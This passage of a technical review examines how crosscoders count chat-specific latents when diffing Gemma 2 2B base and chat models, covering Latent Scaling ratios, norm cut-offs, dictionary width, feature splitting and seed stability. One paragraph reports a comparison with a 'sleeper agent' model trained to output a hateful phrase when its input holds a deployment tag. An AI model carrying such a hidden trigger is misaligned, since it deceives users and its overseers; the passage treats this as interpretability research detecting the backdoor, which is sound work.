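Complete Shrinkage leaves the base model's share of a concept in the reconstruction error, whereas Latent Decoupling leaves it in the reconstruction. The researchers therefore compute two ratios, one with the errors as targets and one with the reconstructions.

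For the error fits, they first remove the latent's own contribution from the reconstruction. Otherwise, the chat error would contain almost none of the concept, because the latent already accounts for it, and the ratio's denominator would be close to zero.

In an idealised dictionary where directions do not overlap, the two ratios would be:

| Situation | Reconstruction ratio | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|
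| Concept new in the chat model | 0 | 0 |
| Complete Shrinkage, base strength 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Latent Decoupling, equal strength in both models | 1 | 0 |
| Ordinary shared latent | 1 | 1 |

A latent that suffers from only one artefact passes the test for the other, so both ratios are necessary.

The error ratio also undoes the effect of the L1 penalty on the score. The concept in the earlier example has strength 0.3 in the base model and 1.0 in the chat model. At the heaviest penalty in that example, the chat direction has length 0.7, so the base fit is 0.3/0.7 = 0.43 and the chat fit is 1/0.7 = 1.43. Their ratio is 0.3, as it is at every other penalty, so a cut-off of 0.2 on the error ratio always excludes this concept. This cut-off limits the base strength to one fifth of the chat strength, as the 0.9 norm cut-off would without a penalty.

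The reconstruction ratio is harder to interpret because real directions overlap. Suppose a new concept has strength 1 in the chat model, and its direction has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with that of a shared concept, which is present on the same tokens at strength 2 in both models. The base reconstruction then extends 0.6 along the new direction and the chat reconstruction 1.6, so the ratio is 0.38 even though the base model lacks the new concept completely. Minder and colleagues expect non-zero ratios even for genuinely new latents, so they set a looser limit on this ratio than on the error ratio. They count a chat-only latent as chat-specific if its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5 and its error ratio is below 0.2.

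The looser limit affects which concepts remain on the list. Among 15 interpretable latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder, the one for personal questions to the model has a reconstruction ratio of 0.43, one for missing information has 0.38, and one for false information from the user has 0.33. A limit of 0.4 would remove the first, and a limit of 0.3 would remove all three. At 0.2, only five of the 15 would clearly remain. These latents are among the most plausible effects of chat tuning that the crosscoder found, so a stricter limit doesn't necessarily give a better list.

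### False chat-only latents on Gemma 2 2B

The researchers used a single cut-off ratio of 0.6 to estimate how many chat-only latents are false. In the L1 crosscoder, 2,132 of the 3,176 chat-only latents (67.1 percent) have a higher ratio, compared with 1 of 134 in the BatchTopK crosscoder.

Removing these latents leaves 1,044 chat-only latents in the L1 crosscoder and 133 in the BatchTopK crosscoder. The L1 crosscoder then has 8 times as many, down from 24 times.

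The 67 percent figure depends on what counts as evidence that a latent is false. Minder and colleagues also compared the reconstruction ratios of chat-only latents with those of shared latents, which represent concepts that both models have. By this measure, 18 percent of the L1 crosscoder's chat-only latents fall within the central 95 percent of the shared distribution, and 3.5 percent fall within its central half. At least 49 percent of the chat-only latents are therefore false under the fixed cut-off but lie outside that 95 percent range. Many of them probably represent concepts that the base model has in a weaker form or uses on fewer tokens, and neither "new" nor "shared" describes these concepts well.

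The crosscoder released by Kissane and colleagues gives a similar result. Of its 265 chat-only latents, 17.7 percent fall within the central 95 percent of the shared range. Its error ratios are even higher than those of the larger L1 crosscoder, which points to more Complete Shrinkage.

It is also somewhat unclear which ratio the 0.6 cut-off applies to. The researchers describe it as a reconstruction ratio when they discuss these rates, but their glossary uses the same symbol for a ratio fitted to the whole activation. For a latent with no base direction, the base fit to the whole activation is the sum of the fits to the reconstruction and the error. A latent with a reconstruction ratio of 0.45 and an error ratio of 0.18 passes the chat-specific test, but its ratio on the whole activation is about 0.63, which would make it false if the cut-off applies to that ratio.

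In the L1 crosscoder, latents that are active more often tend to have higher error ratios (rank correlation 0.83), so an error cut-off removes mainly the most frequently active latents. The BatchTopK crosscoder has no such correlation.

### The count at different ratio cut-offs

Minder and colleagues also report how many latents fall below four cut-offs on the ratio:

| Ratio below | BatchTopK | L1 | BatchTopK divided by L1 |
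|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 301 | 13 | 23 |
| 0.4 | 979 | 201 | 4.9 |
| 0.6 | 2,035 | 982 | 2.1 |
| 0.8 | 3,269 | 2,970 | 1.1 |

Here the BatchTopK crosscoder has more new latents than the L1 crosscoder, whereas the L1 crosscoder had more by relative norm difference. As the cut-off rises, the ratio of BatchTopK's count to L1's falls from 23 to almost 1.

The table's BatchTopK column must cover more latents than the matched comparison it seems to come from, possibly the whole dictionary. For that comparison, which they describe elsewhere in the paper, the researchers took all 3,176 chat-only latents from the L1 crosscoder and the 3,176 latents with the highest relative norm difference from the BatchTopK crosscoder, and counted those with both ratios below a given cut-off. The BatchTopK count at 0.8 is 3,269, which is more than this set contains. In the four other model pairs they tested, the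 BatchTopK count at 0.8 also exceeds the number of L1 chat-only latents, so a typing error is unlikely.

The L1 column may cover only chat-only latents. On Gemma, the 982 latents below 0.6 and the 2,132 above it add up to 3,114, or 62 fewer than the 3,176 chat-only latents. The researchers leave out latents with a negative base fit, up to 47 in this crosscoder, which could explain most of the gap. But in the two Llama pairs, the same two counts add up to more than the number of chat-only latents, so this reading doesn't fit them.

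If the two columns cover different sets, the comparison favours BatchTopK, because its latents come from a larger pool. In a matched comparison, its lead at 0.8 could be at most 7 percent, but it would probably still lead at 0.2 and 0.4. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the relative norm difference correlates strongly with both ratios (0.73 for reconstruction and 0.87 for error), so most latents with low ratios should rank high enough by norm to be in the matched set. The researchers' plot of the matched comparison also shows BatchTopK well ahead at every cut-off. The factors of 23 and 4.9 are best read as upper estimates.

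The order of the two filters creates a larger uncertainty. Removing the false latents from the BatchTopK crosscoder's chat-only set leaves 133. Using the ratio alone gives 301 at the strictest cut-off and 3,269 at the loosest. For the L1 crosscoder, the norm cut-off followed by the 0.6 ratio leaves 1,044 latents, while a ratio below 0.2 leaves 13. All five are defensible corrected counts for the same two language models.

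### Cut-offs on the relative norm difference

With a cut-off of 0.9, the base direction can be up to 20 percent as long as the chat direction. A stricter cut-off of 0.95 lowers that limit to 10 percent.

The scores and ranks that Minder and colleagues list for their interpretable latents show roughly how the BatchTopK count falls as the cut-off rises:

| Cut-off | Longest base direction, as a share of the chat direction | BatchTopK latents remaining |
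|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 20% | 134 |
| 0.907 | 19% | about 93 |
| 0.917 | 17% | about 50 |
| 0.925 | 15% | about 24 |
| 0.95 | 10% | 1 |

Raising the cut-off from 0.90 to 0.91 removes about a third of the latents or more, because many score just above 0.90. For example, the latent that becomes active after the model has refused a request scores 0.902 and ranks 122nd, and the twelve latents ranked below it score between 0.900 and 0.902. If latents are as dense just below the cut-off, lowering it to 0.89 would add dozens more.

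The L1 crosscoder is much less sensitive to the same change. Its 1,963rd latent scores 0.964, so at least 1,963 of its 3,176 chat-only latents pass a cut-off of 0.95. At that cut-off, it has at least about 2,000 times as many chat-only latents as the BatchTopK crosscoder, compared with 24 times at 0.9.

When Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared how often exclusive and shared latents are active in Anthropic's models, they counted a latent as exclusive if its relative norm was above 0.95 or below 0.05. They give no formula for the relative norm. It is close to 0.5 for shared latents and close to 0 or 1 for exclusive ones, which fits both formulas in the literature. Under the formula of Minder and colleagues, a chat-exclusive latent's base direction can be up to 10 percent of the length of its chat direction. Under that of Jiralerspong and Bricken, the maximum is 5.3 percent, equivalent to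 a cutoff of 0.974 on the scale used for Gemma.

Either way, the Anthropic limit is at least twice as strict as 0.9, and at most one latent in the Gemma BatchTopK crosscoder would pass it. The original crosscoder note by Lindsey and colleagues gives neither a formula nor a cut-off for its four to five thousand model-specific latents. The exact cut-off matters little there because the clusters are well separated, but it determines the count in a BatchTopK crosscoder, where the chat-only latents are the tail of a continuous distribution.

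Tightening the norm cut-off cannot replace Latent Scaling in an L1 crosscoder, because false latents do not have longer base directions than genuine ones. Complete Shrinkage can reduce a false latent's base norm to exactly zero. Minder and colleagues looked up the ranks by relative norm difference of the 100 latents with the lowest error ratios, and the two rankings agreed only to a limited extent.

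### Latents in no category

The three classes leave gaps from 0.1 to 0.4 and from 0.6 to 0.9. Latents in the chat-side gap have a base direction 20 to 80 percent as long as their chat direction.

| Crosscoder | Latents in no class | Share of dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| L1, 73,728 latents | 15,546 | 21% |
| BatchTopK, 73,728 latents | 11,216 | 15% |
| Kissane and colleagues, 16,384 latents | 1,369 | 8% |

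Some of the unclassified latents may be dead, but most of those in the larger L1 crosscoder cannot be. It had about 5,750 dead latents after its first pass through the data, so at least 9,800 of its unclassified latents were in use. The BatchTopK crosscoder has about 84 unclassified latents for every chat-only one. Minder and colleagues do not report how many are on the chat side and how many on the base side.

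Some BatchTopK latents that score below 0.9 on the norm test still look new by their reconstruction ratios. The table of ratio cut-offs lists 301 latents with a ratio below 0.2, but the crosscoder has only 134 chat-only latents, so at least 167 of the 301 score below 0.9 on the norm test. The true number is probably nearer 250, because only about 50 of the 134 chat-only latents have a ratio below 0.2.

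A latent can have a substantial base direction and still a low ratio because Latent Scaling uses only the chat direction. A base direction that points elsewhere adds to the latent's base norm but barely affects the fit. This happens in the earlier example of a latent for a new concept that absorbs 0.3 of a shared one. Its relative norm difference of 0.86 falls outside every class, but its error ratio is 0.3 × 0.3 / 1.09 ≈ 0.08, far below the limit of 0.2.

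Unclassified latents could therefore include real additions that a norm-based count misses. They also include concepts that chat tuning strengthened but did not create. For example, a latent whose base direction is half as long as its chat direction scores 0.75. If the true strengths differ by the same factor, tuning doubled the strength of an existing concept, and a count of new features should exclude it. But readers can't tell how common such changes are if a study reports only the chat-only class.

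### Larger activations in the chat model

The chat version of Gemma has larger activation norms than the base version, which shifts every score towards the chat end. Minder and colleagues attribute the larger norms to the chat model amplifying representations that both models share.

Suppose every activation in the chat model is 1.25 times as long as in the base model, with nothing else changed. A concept that both models use equally, relative to their own scale, would have a base direction 80 percent as long as its chat direction. Its score would be 0.6, at the edge of the shared class. Any larger factor would put it outside that class, even though chat tuning did not change this concept specifically.

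The same factor shifts both cut-offs. Relative to each model's scale, a latent now counts as chat-only if the base model uses its concept at most 25 percent as strongly as the chat model does, rather than 20 percent. The limit for a base-only latent falls from 20 to 16 percent. This raises the chat-only count and lowers the base-only count, so some of the imbalance between them can come from scale alone.

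Latent Scaling has the same problem, because its targets are also longer in the chat model. In the example, an equally shared concept has a ratio of 0.8 instead of 1, so a limit of 0.2 again counts concepts as chat-only when the base model uses them 25 percent as strongly as the chat model. Comparing chat-only latents with the distribution of shared latents avoids part of this error, since the shared ratios fall by the same factor. This is a reason to prefer the comparison to a fixed cut-off such as 0.6.

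Researchers can also remove an overall difference in scale between the two models' activations before training. Lindsey and colleagues normalised each layer's activations separately in their cross-layer crosscoder so that every layer contributed about equally to the loss, and the same step works for two models. This normalisation would not correct a scale change that affects some directions more than others.

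### Old concepts in new contexts

Latent Scaling ignores tokens on which the latent is inactive, since fᵢ is zero there. The base model may use the same concept on any number of those tokens without raising the ratio.

In the earlier example, both models use a concept on 60 tokens, and each model uses it alone on another 20. In the two-latent solution, the base model uses the concept on 60 of the chat-only latent's 80 tokens, so the reconstruction ratio is 0.75 and the latent fails the test. In the three-latent solution, the chat-only latent is active only on the 20 tokens where the chat model alone uses the concept. Both ratios are 0, so the latent passes at any cut-off, even though the base model uses the concept on 80 other tokens.

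BatchTopK's false rate could be low partly because it favours the three-latent solution, which stores old concepts in a way the test cannot detect. Evidence from Gemma suggests otherwise. The three-latent solution would leave a shared latent with the same direction as the chat-only one, and Minder and colleagues found no such match. However, their search would have missed a match that scores between 0.6 and 0.9, or a concept that the base model spreads over several latents.

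This is likely to happen with refusal. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues suggest that a base model may already represent an assistant refusing a request, while the tuned model's version of the concept also includes context from the user's prompt. A chat-only refusal latent with a ratio near zero could therefore reflect either a changed version of an existing concept or an entirely new one.

To help separate the two, Lindsey and colleagues propose another method, applying an SAE trained on the base model to the chat model and looking for latents that are active in one model but not the other on the same prompt. All of these latents come from the base model's dictionary, so any that become active in new places are old concepts that the chat model uses in new ways. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that crosscoders become the better choice when fine-tuning uses more compute relative to pretraining.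 For most present-day chat models that share is small, which would favour using the base model's SAE to check a crosscoder's count.

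## What happens to the count when the dictionary gets wider?

Kissane and colleagues released an L1 crosscoder with 16,384 latents for Gemma 2 2B and its chat version in October 2024, and Minder and colleagues later trained one with 73,728 latents for the same two models. Both crosscoders read the residual stream at the same point, which one group calls the output of layer 13 and the other calls the input to layer 14. Minder and colleagues sorted the latents of both using the same cut-offs on the relative norm difference.

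| Class | 16,384 latents | 73,728 latents | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat-only | 265 (1.6%) | 3,176 (4.3%) | 12.0 times |
| Base-only | 98 (0.6%) | 1,437 (1.9%) | 14.7 times |
| Shared | 14,652 (89.4%) | 53,569 (72.7%) | 3.7 times |
| In no class | 1,369 (8.4%) | 15,546 (21.1%) | 11.4 times |

The wider crosscoder has 4.5 times as many latents as the narrower one, but 12 times as many chat-only latents. If the chat-only share had stayed at 1.6 percent, the wider crosscoder would have about 1,190 chat-only latents instead of 3,176.

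Width alone does not determine the share of chat-only latents. Anthropic's original crosscoder on Claude 3 Sonnet had 1 million latents, and each of its outer clusters held only about half a percent of them, a smaller share than the chat-only class has in either Gemma crosscoder. However, the Claude and Gemma crosscoders differ in their language models as well as their width. The two Gemma crosscoders use the same language models, but the two groups trained them differently in several ways besides width.

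### Other differences between the two crosscoders

| | Kissane and colleagues | Minder and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Web text | The Pile, without copyrighted works | FineWeb |
| Chat text | LMSYS-Chat-1M, with plain speaker labels | LMSYS-Chat-1M, with Gemma's template |
| Training tokens | 400 million | about 200 million, used twice |
| Penalty weight | 2 | 0.04, then 0.041 |
| L0 | 81 | about 100 |
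| Learning rate | 0.00005 | 0.0001 |
| Variance explained | about 78% | about 84% |

The two penalty weights cannot be compared directly, because a penalty's effect depends on the size of the activations and the exact form of the reconstruction error. L0 and the test results are better for comparing the two crosscoders. The narrower crosscoder has a lower L0 and higher error ratios in the Latent Scaling test, so more Complete Shrinkage probably raised its chat-only share. The gap between 1.6 and 4.3 percent might have been larger without this extra shrinkage.

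Both crosscoders processed about 400 million activation pairs in total, but the wider one was trained on each token twice and had 4.5 times as many latents. Kissane and colleagues chose most of their settings from experience with SAEs and did not tune them systematically. No published experiment appears to isolate how the web text or the learning rate affects the count. Both crosscoders used chat text from the same collection, and the important difference in that text is its formatting.

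### Chat formatting in the training text

Kissane and colleagues marked the turns with the plain labels "User:" and "Assistant:" because Gemma's template often broke the base model. They considered using the template for the chat model alone, but the two models would then have read different tokens before each message. They also suspected that some chat-specific features would be active mainly on the template tokens they had left out.

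Minder and colleagues kept the template, and their results support that suspicion. In their BatchTopK crosscoder, 40 percent of the chat-only latents are active mainly on template tokens. The share of activations on template tokens varies widely between latents. It is 97 percent for the latent that is active after a refusal, 93 percent for one related to requests for detailed information, 27 percent for one that detects requests for harmful instructions, and 16 percent for one that detects false statements by the user.

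A crosscoder trained without the template could still learn the last two from the user's own words. It might lose the refusal and detail latents or attach the same concepts to other tokens. Kissane and colleagues found a chat-specific latent that is active at the end of an instruction, just before the assistant replies, where the official format places template tokens.

The template can also make one concept count twice. The BatchTopK crosscoder has two chat-only latents for false information from the user, and 48 percent of the second one's activations are on template tokens. Minder and colleagues describe the two as similar, except that the second responds more strongly to the template.

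Formatting probably does not explain the whole gap between the two crosscoders. Minder and colleagues report the 40 percent figure only for BatchTopK. If it also held for their L1 crosscoder, removing the template latents would leave about 1,900, still seven times the narrow crosscoder's count. About 62 percent of the chat-only latents would have to depend on the template to bring the growth down to 4.5 times. In Anthropic's models, removing chat transcripts from the training text reduced the number of exclusive latents by only about a fifth.

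It is not obvious which format gives the better count. People use the chat model through its template, so a crosscoder trained without it misses part of what chat tuning did. But a base model that can't handle the template will have odd activations on the template tokens, and some of the difference between the models on those tokens may come from the unfamiliar layout rather than from new concepts. Minder and colleagues used a third format for their two Llama pairs. They replaced several template tokens with ordinary text because the Llama models have very different embeddings for some of them.

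### Latent Scaling on the narrower crosscoder

A wider L1 crosscoder could also have more chat-only latents because it has more false ones. But chat-only latents overlap with shared latents by almost the same amount in both crosscoders. In the narrow one, 17.7 percent of chat-only latents have reconstruction ratios within the central 95 percent of the shared range, compared with 18 percent in the wide one. Within the central half of that range, the shares are 1.1 percent in the narrow one and 3.5 percent in the wide one.

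Judged by the 95 percent range, about 47 of the 265 chat-only latents in the narrow crosscoder look shared, compared with about 570 of the 3,176 in the wide one. Removing them leaves about 218 in the narrow crosscoder and 2,600 in the wide one, which is still about 12 times as many.

The stricter test, a ratio above 0.6, removes 67 percent of the chat-only latents in the wide crosscoder and leaves 1,044. Minder and colleagues do not report the matching figure for the narrow one. If the test removed none of its 265 latents, the corrected count would have grown by a factor of 3.9, slightly less than the width did. If it removed 67 percent there too, the count would have grown by a factor of 12. Both crosscoders are public, so running the test on the narrow one could show whether the number of genuine chat-only latents grows faster than the dictionary.

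Shrinkage may not fully explain the higher error ratios in the narrow crosscoder. A narrow dictionary leaves more of both models' activations unexplained, 22 percent here compared with about 16 percent with a wider one. Unexplained concepts that the two models share appear in both error terms. If such a concept overlaps with the direction of a chat-only latent, it moves the error ratio towards 1 even when the latent's own concept is new.

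### Competition for a limited number of latents

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues studied how a shortage of latents affects those exclusive to one model. In Anthropic's crosscoders, these exclusive latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to unrelated contexts. Minder and colleagues also observed that exclusive latents are often active more frequently than shared ones in both of their Gemma crosscoders. A latent that mixes several concepts still adds only one to the count.

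To look for the cause, the Anthropic researchers generated artificial activations for two models from a known set of features, some shared and some exclusive to one model, and trained crosscoders on them in two settings.

| Learnable latents | True shared features | True exclusive features, per model | Total | Exclusive latents compared with shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 300 | 75 | 450 | active about equally often |
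| 1,024 | 500 | 100 | 700 | active more often |

The note lists 300 shared and 75 exclusive features for the first setting, 450 in total. Although 300 and 75 make 375, the total is correct if each of the two models has 75 exclusive features, since 300 + 2 × 75 = 450. For the other setting, the note states that the 100 exclusive features are per model, which gives 500 + 2 × 100 = 700.

The crosscoder has about nine latents for each true feature in the first setting and about one and a half in the second. The extra activity appeared even though latents still outnumbered features. The number of features also changed, from 450 to 700, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of width. But the proposed explanation depends on the ratio of latents to features.

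The loss tends to favor shared latents over exclusive ones. A shared latent incurs the sparsity penalty on two decoder norms instead of one, but it also reduces the error in two models. Suppose that, on each token where a concept occurs, representing it lowers the error by 5 and adds a penalty of 3 for each model that has the concept. A shared latent then lowers the loss by 4 per token and an exclusive latent by 2. If a shared concept occurs on 600 tokens and an exclusive one on 1,000, representing the shared concept lowers the total loss by 2,400 and representing the exclusive one lowers it by 2,000. A crosscoder with one latent to spare will use it for the shared concept, although that concept is rarer. An exclusive latent can make up the difference by covering several concepts, which makes it active more often and harder to interpret.

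Mishra-Sharma and colleagues believe crosscoders on real models are always in this situation, because even Anthropic's largest SAEs come nowhere near representing everything in the model. If so, narrow dictionaries omit some exclusive concepts and merge others.

Competition for latents alone need not make the exclusive share grow with width. Suppose that the nth most common shared concept occurs 1/n as often as the most common one, and that exclusive concepts follow the same pattern but start 20 times rarer. If an exclusive concept must be twice as common as a shared one to get a latent, a dictionary that represents 10,000 shared concepts will represent 250 exclusive ones, and one that represents 20,000 will represent 500, so the share stays the same. It rises only if the dictionary starts to run out of useful shared concepts, or if extra latents separate mixtures that formed when latents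 were scarce. Separating mixtures would fit the Gemma figures, where the number of one-model latents grew much faster than the width. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues did not report how many exclusive latents the crosscoder found in each setting, so their experiment cannot confirm this explanation.

### Designated shared latents

Their remedy is to give the common concepts a cheap place of their own. They mark a small group of latents as shared before training and force each one to use the same decoder direction for both models. The loss becomes

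loss = reconstruction errors + λₛ Σ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖ + λ Σ fⱼ(‖dⱼ‖ + ‖d′ⱼ‖)

where the first sum covers the designated latents and the second covers all others. About 10,000 designated latents out of 250,000, with λₛ at 0.1 to 0.2 times λ, worked well. Because the loss counts the common direction of a designated latent only once, the latent pays between a twentieth and a tenth of what an ordinary shared latent of the same length pays. It can therefore be active often and account for much of what the two models have in common. The remaining latents have less shared structure to explain, so the exclusive ones face less competition.

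After this change, exclusive latents were active about as often as shared ones, and most represented a single concept. When the researchers compared a small base model with a version tuned only to be helpful, the exclusive latents mostly concerned tool use and chatbot behaviour. They also compared a helpful model with a "sleeper agent", a model trained to repeat a hateful phrase when its input contains a deployment tag. About 90 percent of the exclusive latents in that comparison related to this known behaviour.

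The two models' counts of exclusive latents stayed nearly equal, and the note does not report whether the total rose or fell. The remedy makes each counted latent easier to interpret, but the researcher sets the size of the designated group and its discount. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues chose the discount by checking that exclusive latents were no more active than shared ones. That is a sensible target, but it does not determine how many exclusive latents there should be.

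Later studies chose other values. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) forces 6 percent of latents to be shared and gives them a multiplier of 0.05. In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, designated shared latents did not fully remove the difference in activity. Latents exclusive to the mixture-of-experts model were active more often than shared ones, and those exclusive to the dense model were active less often. *Delta-Crosscoder* reports that designated shared latents do not solve the problem for models fine-tuned on a narrow task, because the changes are too small and rare to compete for latents.

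Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025), in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, dropped the shared dictionary to avoid the crosscoder's bias towards shared latents. They trained one BatchTopK SAE on the chat model's activations at layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B and another on the difference between the chat and base activations, then used Latent Scaling to find the chat-specific latents. Both SAEs had many more of these than the crosscoder. In the SAEs, latents with a Latent Scaling ratio of at most 0.3 were also about as active as shared ones, whereas in the crosscoder they were more active. This suggests that the BatchTopK crosscoder's 134 chat-only latents are an undercount. However, the SAE counts rely on this ratio alone, since an SAE has no second decoder norm, and an SAE on the chat model will tend to miss old concepts that chat tuning put to new uses.

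### Feature splitting

A wider dictionary also describes the same concepts in finer detail. At a fixed L0, this follows from arithmetic, because the average latent is active on a fraction of tokens equal to L0 divided by the width. That fraction is about one token in 200 in the narrower Gemma crosscoder and one in 740 in the wider one. Two of the eight SAEs that Leask and colleagues trained on GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, have 12,288 and 98,304 latents and the same L0 of 43.9, so the average latent in the larger one is active an eighth as often.

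Feature splitting occurs when one broad latent in a small dictionary becomes several narrow ones in a larger dictionary. The standard example, from earlier work at Anthropic, is a latent for text in base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. In a larger dictionary, it split into three latents, one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ordinary text.

The same process can raise a chat-only count even when the language models stay the same. Suppose chat tuning added a representation of harmful requests that the base model lacks. When a request is about weapons, drugs or fraud, the chat model's activation has a component of strength 10 along a direction shared by all three topics and a component of strength 3 along a direction specific to that topic. The three topics are equally frequent, and all four directions are perpendicular to each other.

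With one latent, the best direction combines the common component with the average of the particular components, leaving a squared error of 6 on each of these tokens out of a total squared length of 109. Three latents, one for each kind, leave no error. Both solutions use one active latent per token, so the three-latent solution is better whenever the dictionary has two spare entries. The chat-only count is therefore 1 in the narrow dictionary and 3 in the wide one. Any two of the three latents have a cosine similarity of 0.92, so a search for near-duplicates would find them, but the count alone doesn't reflect this overlap.

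Splitting can also produce chat-only latents from a latent that is not chat-only. Suppose the chat model represents all three kinds of request with strength 1, while the base model represents weapons with strength 1 but drugs and fraud with only 0.1. A single latent for all three needs a base direction of length 0.4, the average, and scores 0.8, which is below the cut-off. Three separate latents score 0.5, 0.95 and 0.95, so the chat-only count rises from 0 to 2. Here the wider dictionary is more informative because it shows which requests the tuning affected.

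The count can also fall. Leask and colleagues found that some latents in larger SAEs resemble several latents of a smaller one and seem to combine them. To study this, they trained another SAE on the decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE with 49,152 latents. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into components such as science, famous people and German.

Combinations like this can remove a new concept from the chat-only count. Suppose a narrow dictionary has a chat-only latent of strength 1 for "the assistant is about to answer" and five shared latents of strength 1 for topics such as medicine or law. A wide dictionary could keep the topic latents for ordinary text and replace the chat-only latent with five combined ones, such as "the assistant is about to answer a medical question", so that one latent is active on each of those tokens instead of two. If the assistant and topic directions are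 perpendicular, a combined latent has a chat direction of length 1.41 and a base direction of length 1, because the base model represents only the topic. It scores 0.65, which falls in no class. The chat-only count drops from 1 to 0, although the chat model still has the new concept.

This may partly explain why the unclassified share rose from 8 to 21 percent between the two Gemma crosscoders. Shrinkage and dead latents could also contribute, and the published counts do not separate them.

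### New information and finer detail

Some of the additional latents in a wider dictionary represent things the narrower one missed. Leask and colleagues tested this by moving latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If the reconstruction improves, the latent carries new information and they call it novel. If the reconstruction gets worse, the smaller SAE already had that information and now represents it twice, so they call it a reconstruction latent. Testing every combination would take too much compute, but they found that cosine similarity predicts the result fairly well on GPT-2, where a latent is usually novel if its similarity with every latent in the smaller SAE is below 0.7.

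In an SAE with 1,536 latents, 657 (43 percent) had no close match in an SAE with 768. One of these is active on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest counterparts in the smaller SAE have a similarity of only about 0.3. On text where it is active, the smaller SAE's error rises 0.59 above its usual level, compared with 0.29 for the larger SAE, so the smaller SAE is missing something. The other 879 latents resemble latents in the smaller SAE, but since it has only 768, at least 111 of them must share their closest match with another latent.

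At these small sizes, much of the growth comes from new information. Splitting may matter more at larger widths, where the dictionary already covers the most common concepts. None of the SAEs reached a width at which the list was complete. The error fell from 2.72 at 768 latents to 1.14 at 98,304, and it was still falling at the last step. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single width gives a unique and complete list of features, and they advise researchers to try several widths and choose the one that suits the task. That advice works for finding an interesting latent to study, but a count of features depends on the width chosen.

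The same test could clarify the Gemma comparison. Both crosscoders are public and were trained on the same layer, so a researcher could match each of the 3,176 chat-only latents in the wide crosscoder to its closest counterpart in the narrow one. If several wide latents matched the same narrow chat-only latent, that would indicate splitting. A match to a shared latent would suggest either an uneven split or a false chat-only latent. No match would suggest a concept that the narrow dictionary lacked. The matching would need a baseline, because independently trained dictionaries differ even at the same width.

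### Crosscoders trained at more than one width

*Delta-Crosscoder* provides the most direct evidence of splitting in a crosscoder. It adds a loss term that makes latents outside the shared group predict the difference between the two models' activations. In most experiments, the expansion factor was 5 (about 17,000 to 20,000 latents), and one or two dominant latents usually caused the fine-tuned behaviour. With an expansion factor of 32 (about 114,000 latents), the researchers found about six related latents associated with distinct harmful behaviours, and confirmed each one's effect by steering the model with it.

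When the dictionary grew 6.4 times, the number of important latents grew three to six times, even though the fine-tuned model was the same. The distribution of relative norms barely changed, with most latents near the middle and a small tail on the fine-tuned side. The result therefore supports splitting, but not the steep rise in the exclusive share seen in the Gemma comparison. These figures may not hold for chat models, because the design differs from an ordinary crosscoder and narrow fine-tuning may change a model in fewer ways than chat tuning does.

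In the same study, all the crosscoders for one fine-tuned Qwen model had 17,920 latents. With ordinary BatchTopK at k = 200, 8 percent were dead, which left about 16,400 working latents. With the new method, 64 percent were dead, which left about 6,400. Because crosscoders with the same nominal width can differ this much in usable width, a comparison across widths should report how many latents are in use.

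Other recent studies use several widths or justify the one they chose, but not to measure how width affects the count. The sweep in *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* included dictionaries of 8,192 and 16,384 latents. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* uses an expansion factor of 8 and accepts a width and sparsity if the crosscoder explains more than 75 percent of the variance with an L0 of at most 250 in both models. Many widths could pass that test and give different counts. The study also fits its class cut-offs separately for each run, so part of any difference between its counts could come from the cut-offs.

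*ChronoLens* (2026), which uses crosscoders to study how language changes over time, offers a control for the effect of width. It warns that decoder norms can overstate how specific a feature is when training divides one shared mechanism among several features. It therefore also trains a "null" crosscoder with the same data, dictionary size and training procedure, and accepts that the real crosscoder has separated its conditions only if it has at least twice as many specific features as the null one.

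A similar control for chat tuning could not compare a base model with itself if the two decoders started out equal, as they did in the Gemma crosscoders of Minder and colleagues, because the decoders would receive identical updates and never diverge. Two checkpoints from late in the base model's pretraining might work instead. A researcher could train a crosscoder on them at each width and compare its exclusive latents with the chat-only latents at the same width.

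## Would another random seed find the same chat-only latents?

Two crosscoders that differ only in random seed can learn different dictionaries with almost the same loss. The 134 chat-only latents that Minder and colleagues counted with BatchTopK come from a single run. A second run could find a similar number of chat-only latents but not the same ones, so a stable count would not be enough to show that the latents themselves are stable.

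### Similar counts from different lists

Suppose one run yields 134 chat-only latents, a second yields 130, and 44 latents in the first list have a match in the second. The counts differ by 3 percent, but only about a third of each list appears in the other. Together the runs contain 220 different latents.

Chance alone can produce similar counts of chat-only latents across seeds, even when most of the latents differ. Suppose chat tuning added 400 concepts, and each run independently has a one-third chance of storing each concept as a chat-only latent. An average run then has 133 chat-only latents, and about 95 percent of runs have between 115 and 152. Two runs share about 44 on average, because each concept has a one-ninth chance of appearing in both. The count is steady because it sums over 400 uncertain events, but each run still misses about two thirds of the concepts that tuning added.

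The latents can also be more stable than the number classed as chat-only. A second run might have 90 chat-only latents, all with counterparts among the first run's 134. This could easily happen with BatchTopK, where many latents score just above the 0.9 cut-off. If base directions were slightly longer in the second run, dozens of latents would drop out of the chat-only class while remaining in the dictionary. A fair comparison therefore searches the whole second dictionary for each chat-only latent's counterpart before checking the counterpart's class.

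### Matching latents across runs

Latents have no fixed order, so the 500th latent of one run doesn't correspond to the 500th of another. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, pair latents across runs with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity. They run it once on the encoder weights and once on the decoder directions. They count a latent as shared between two runs if both pairings give it the same partner and both cosine similarities are at least 0.7, and they call the rest orphans. The distribution of similarities has two peaks, one at high similarity and one at low, which makes a cut-off between them less arbitrary.

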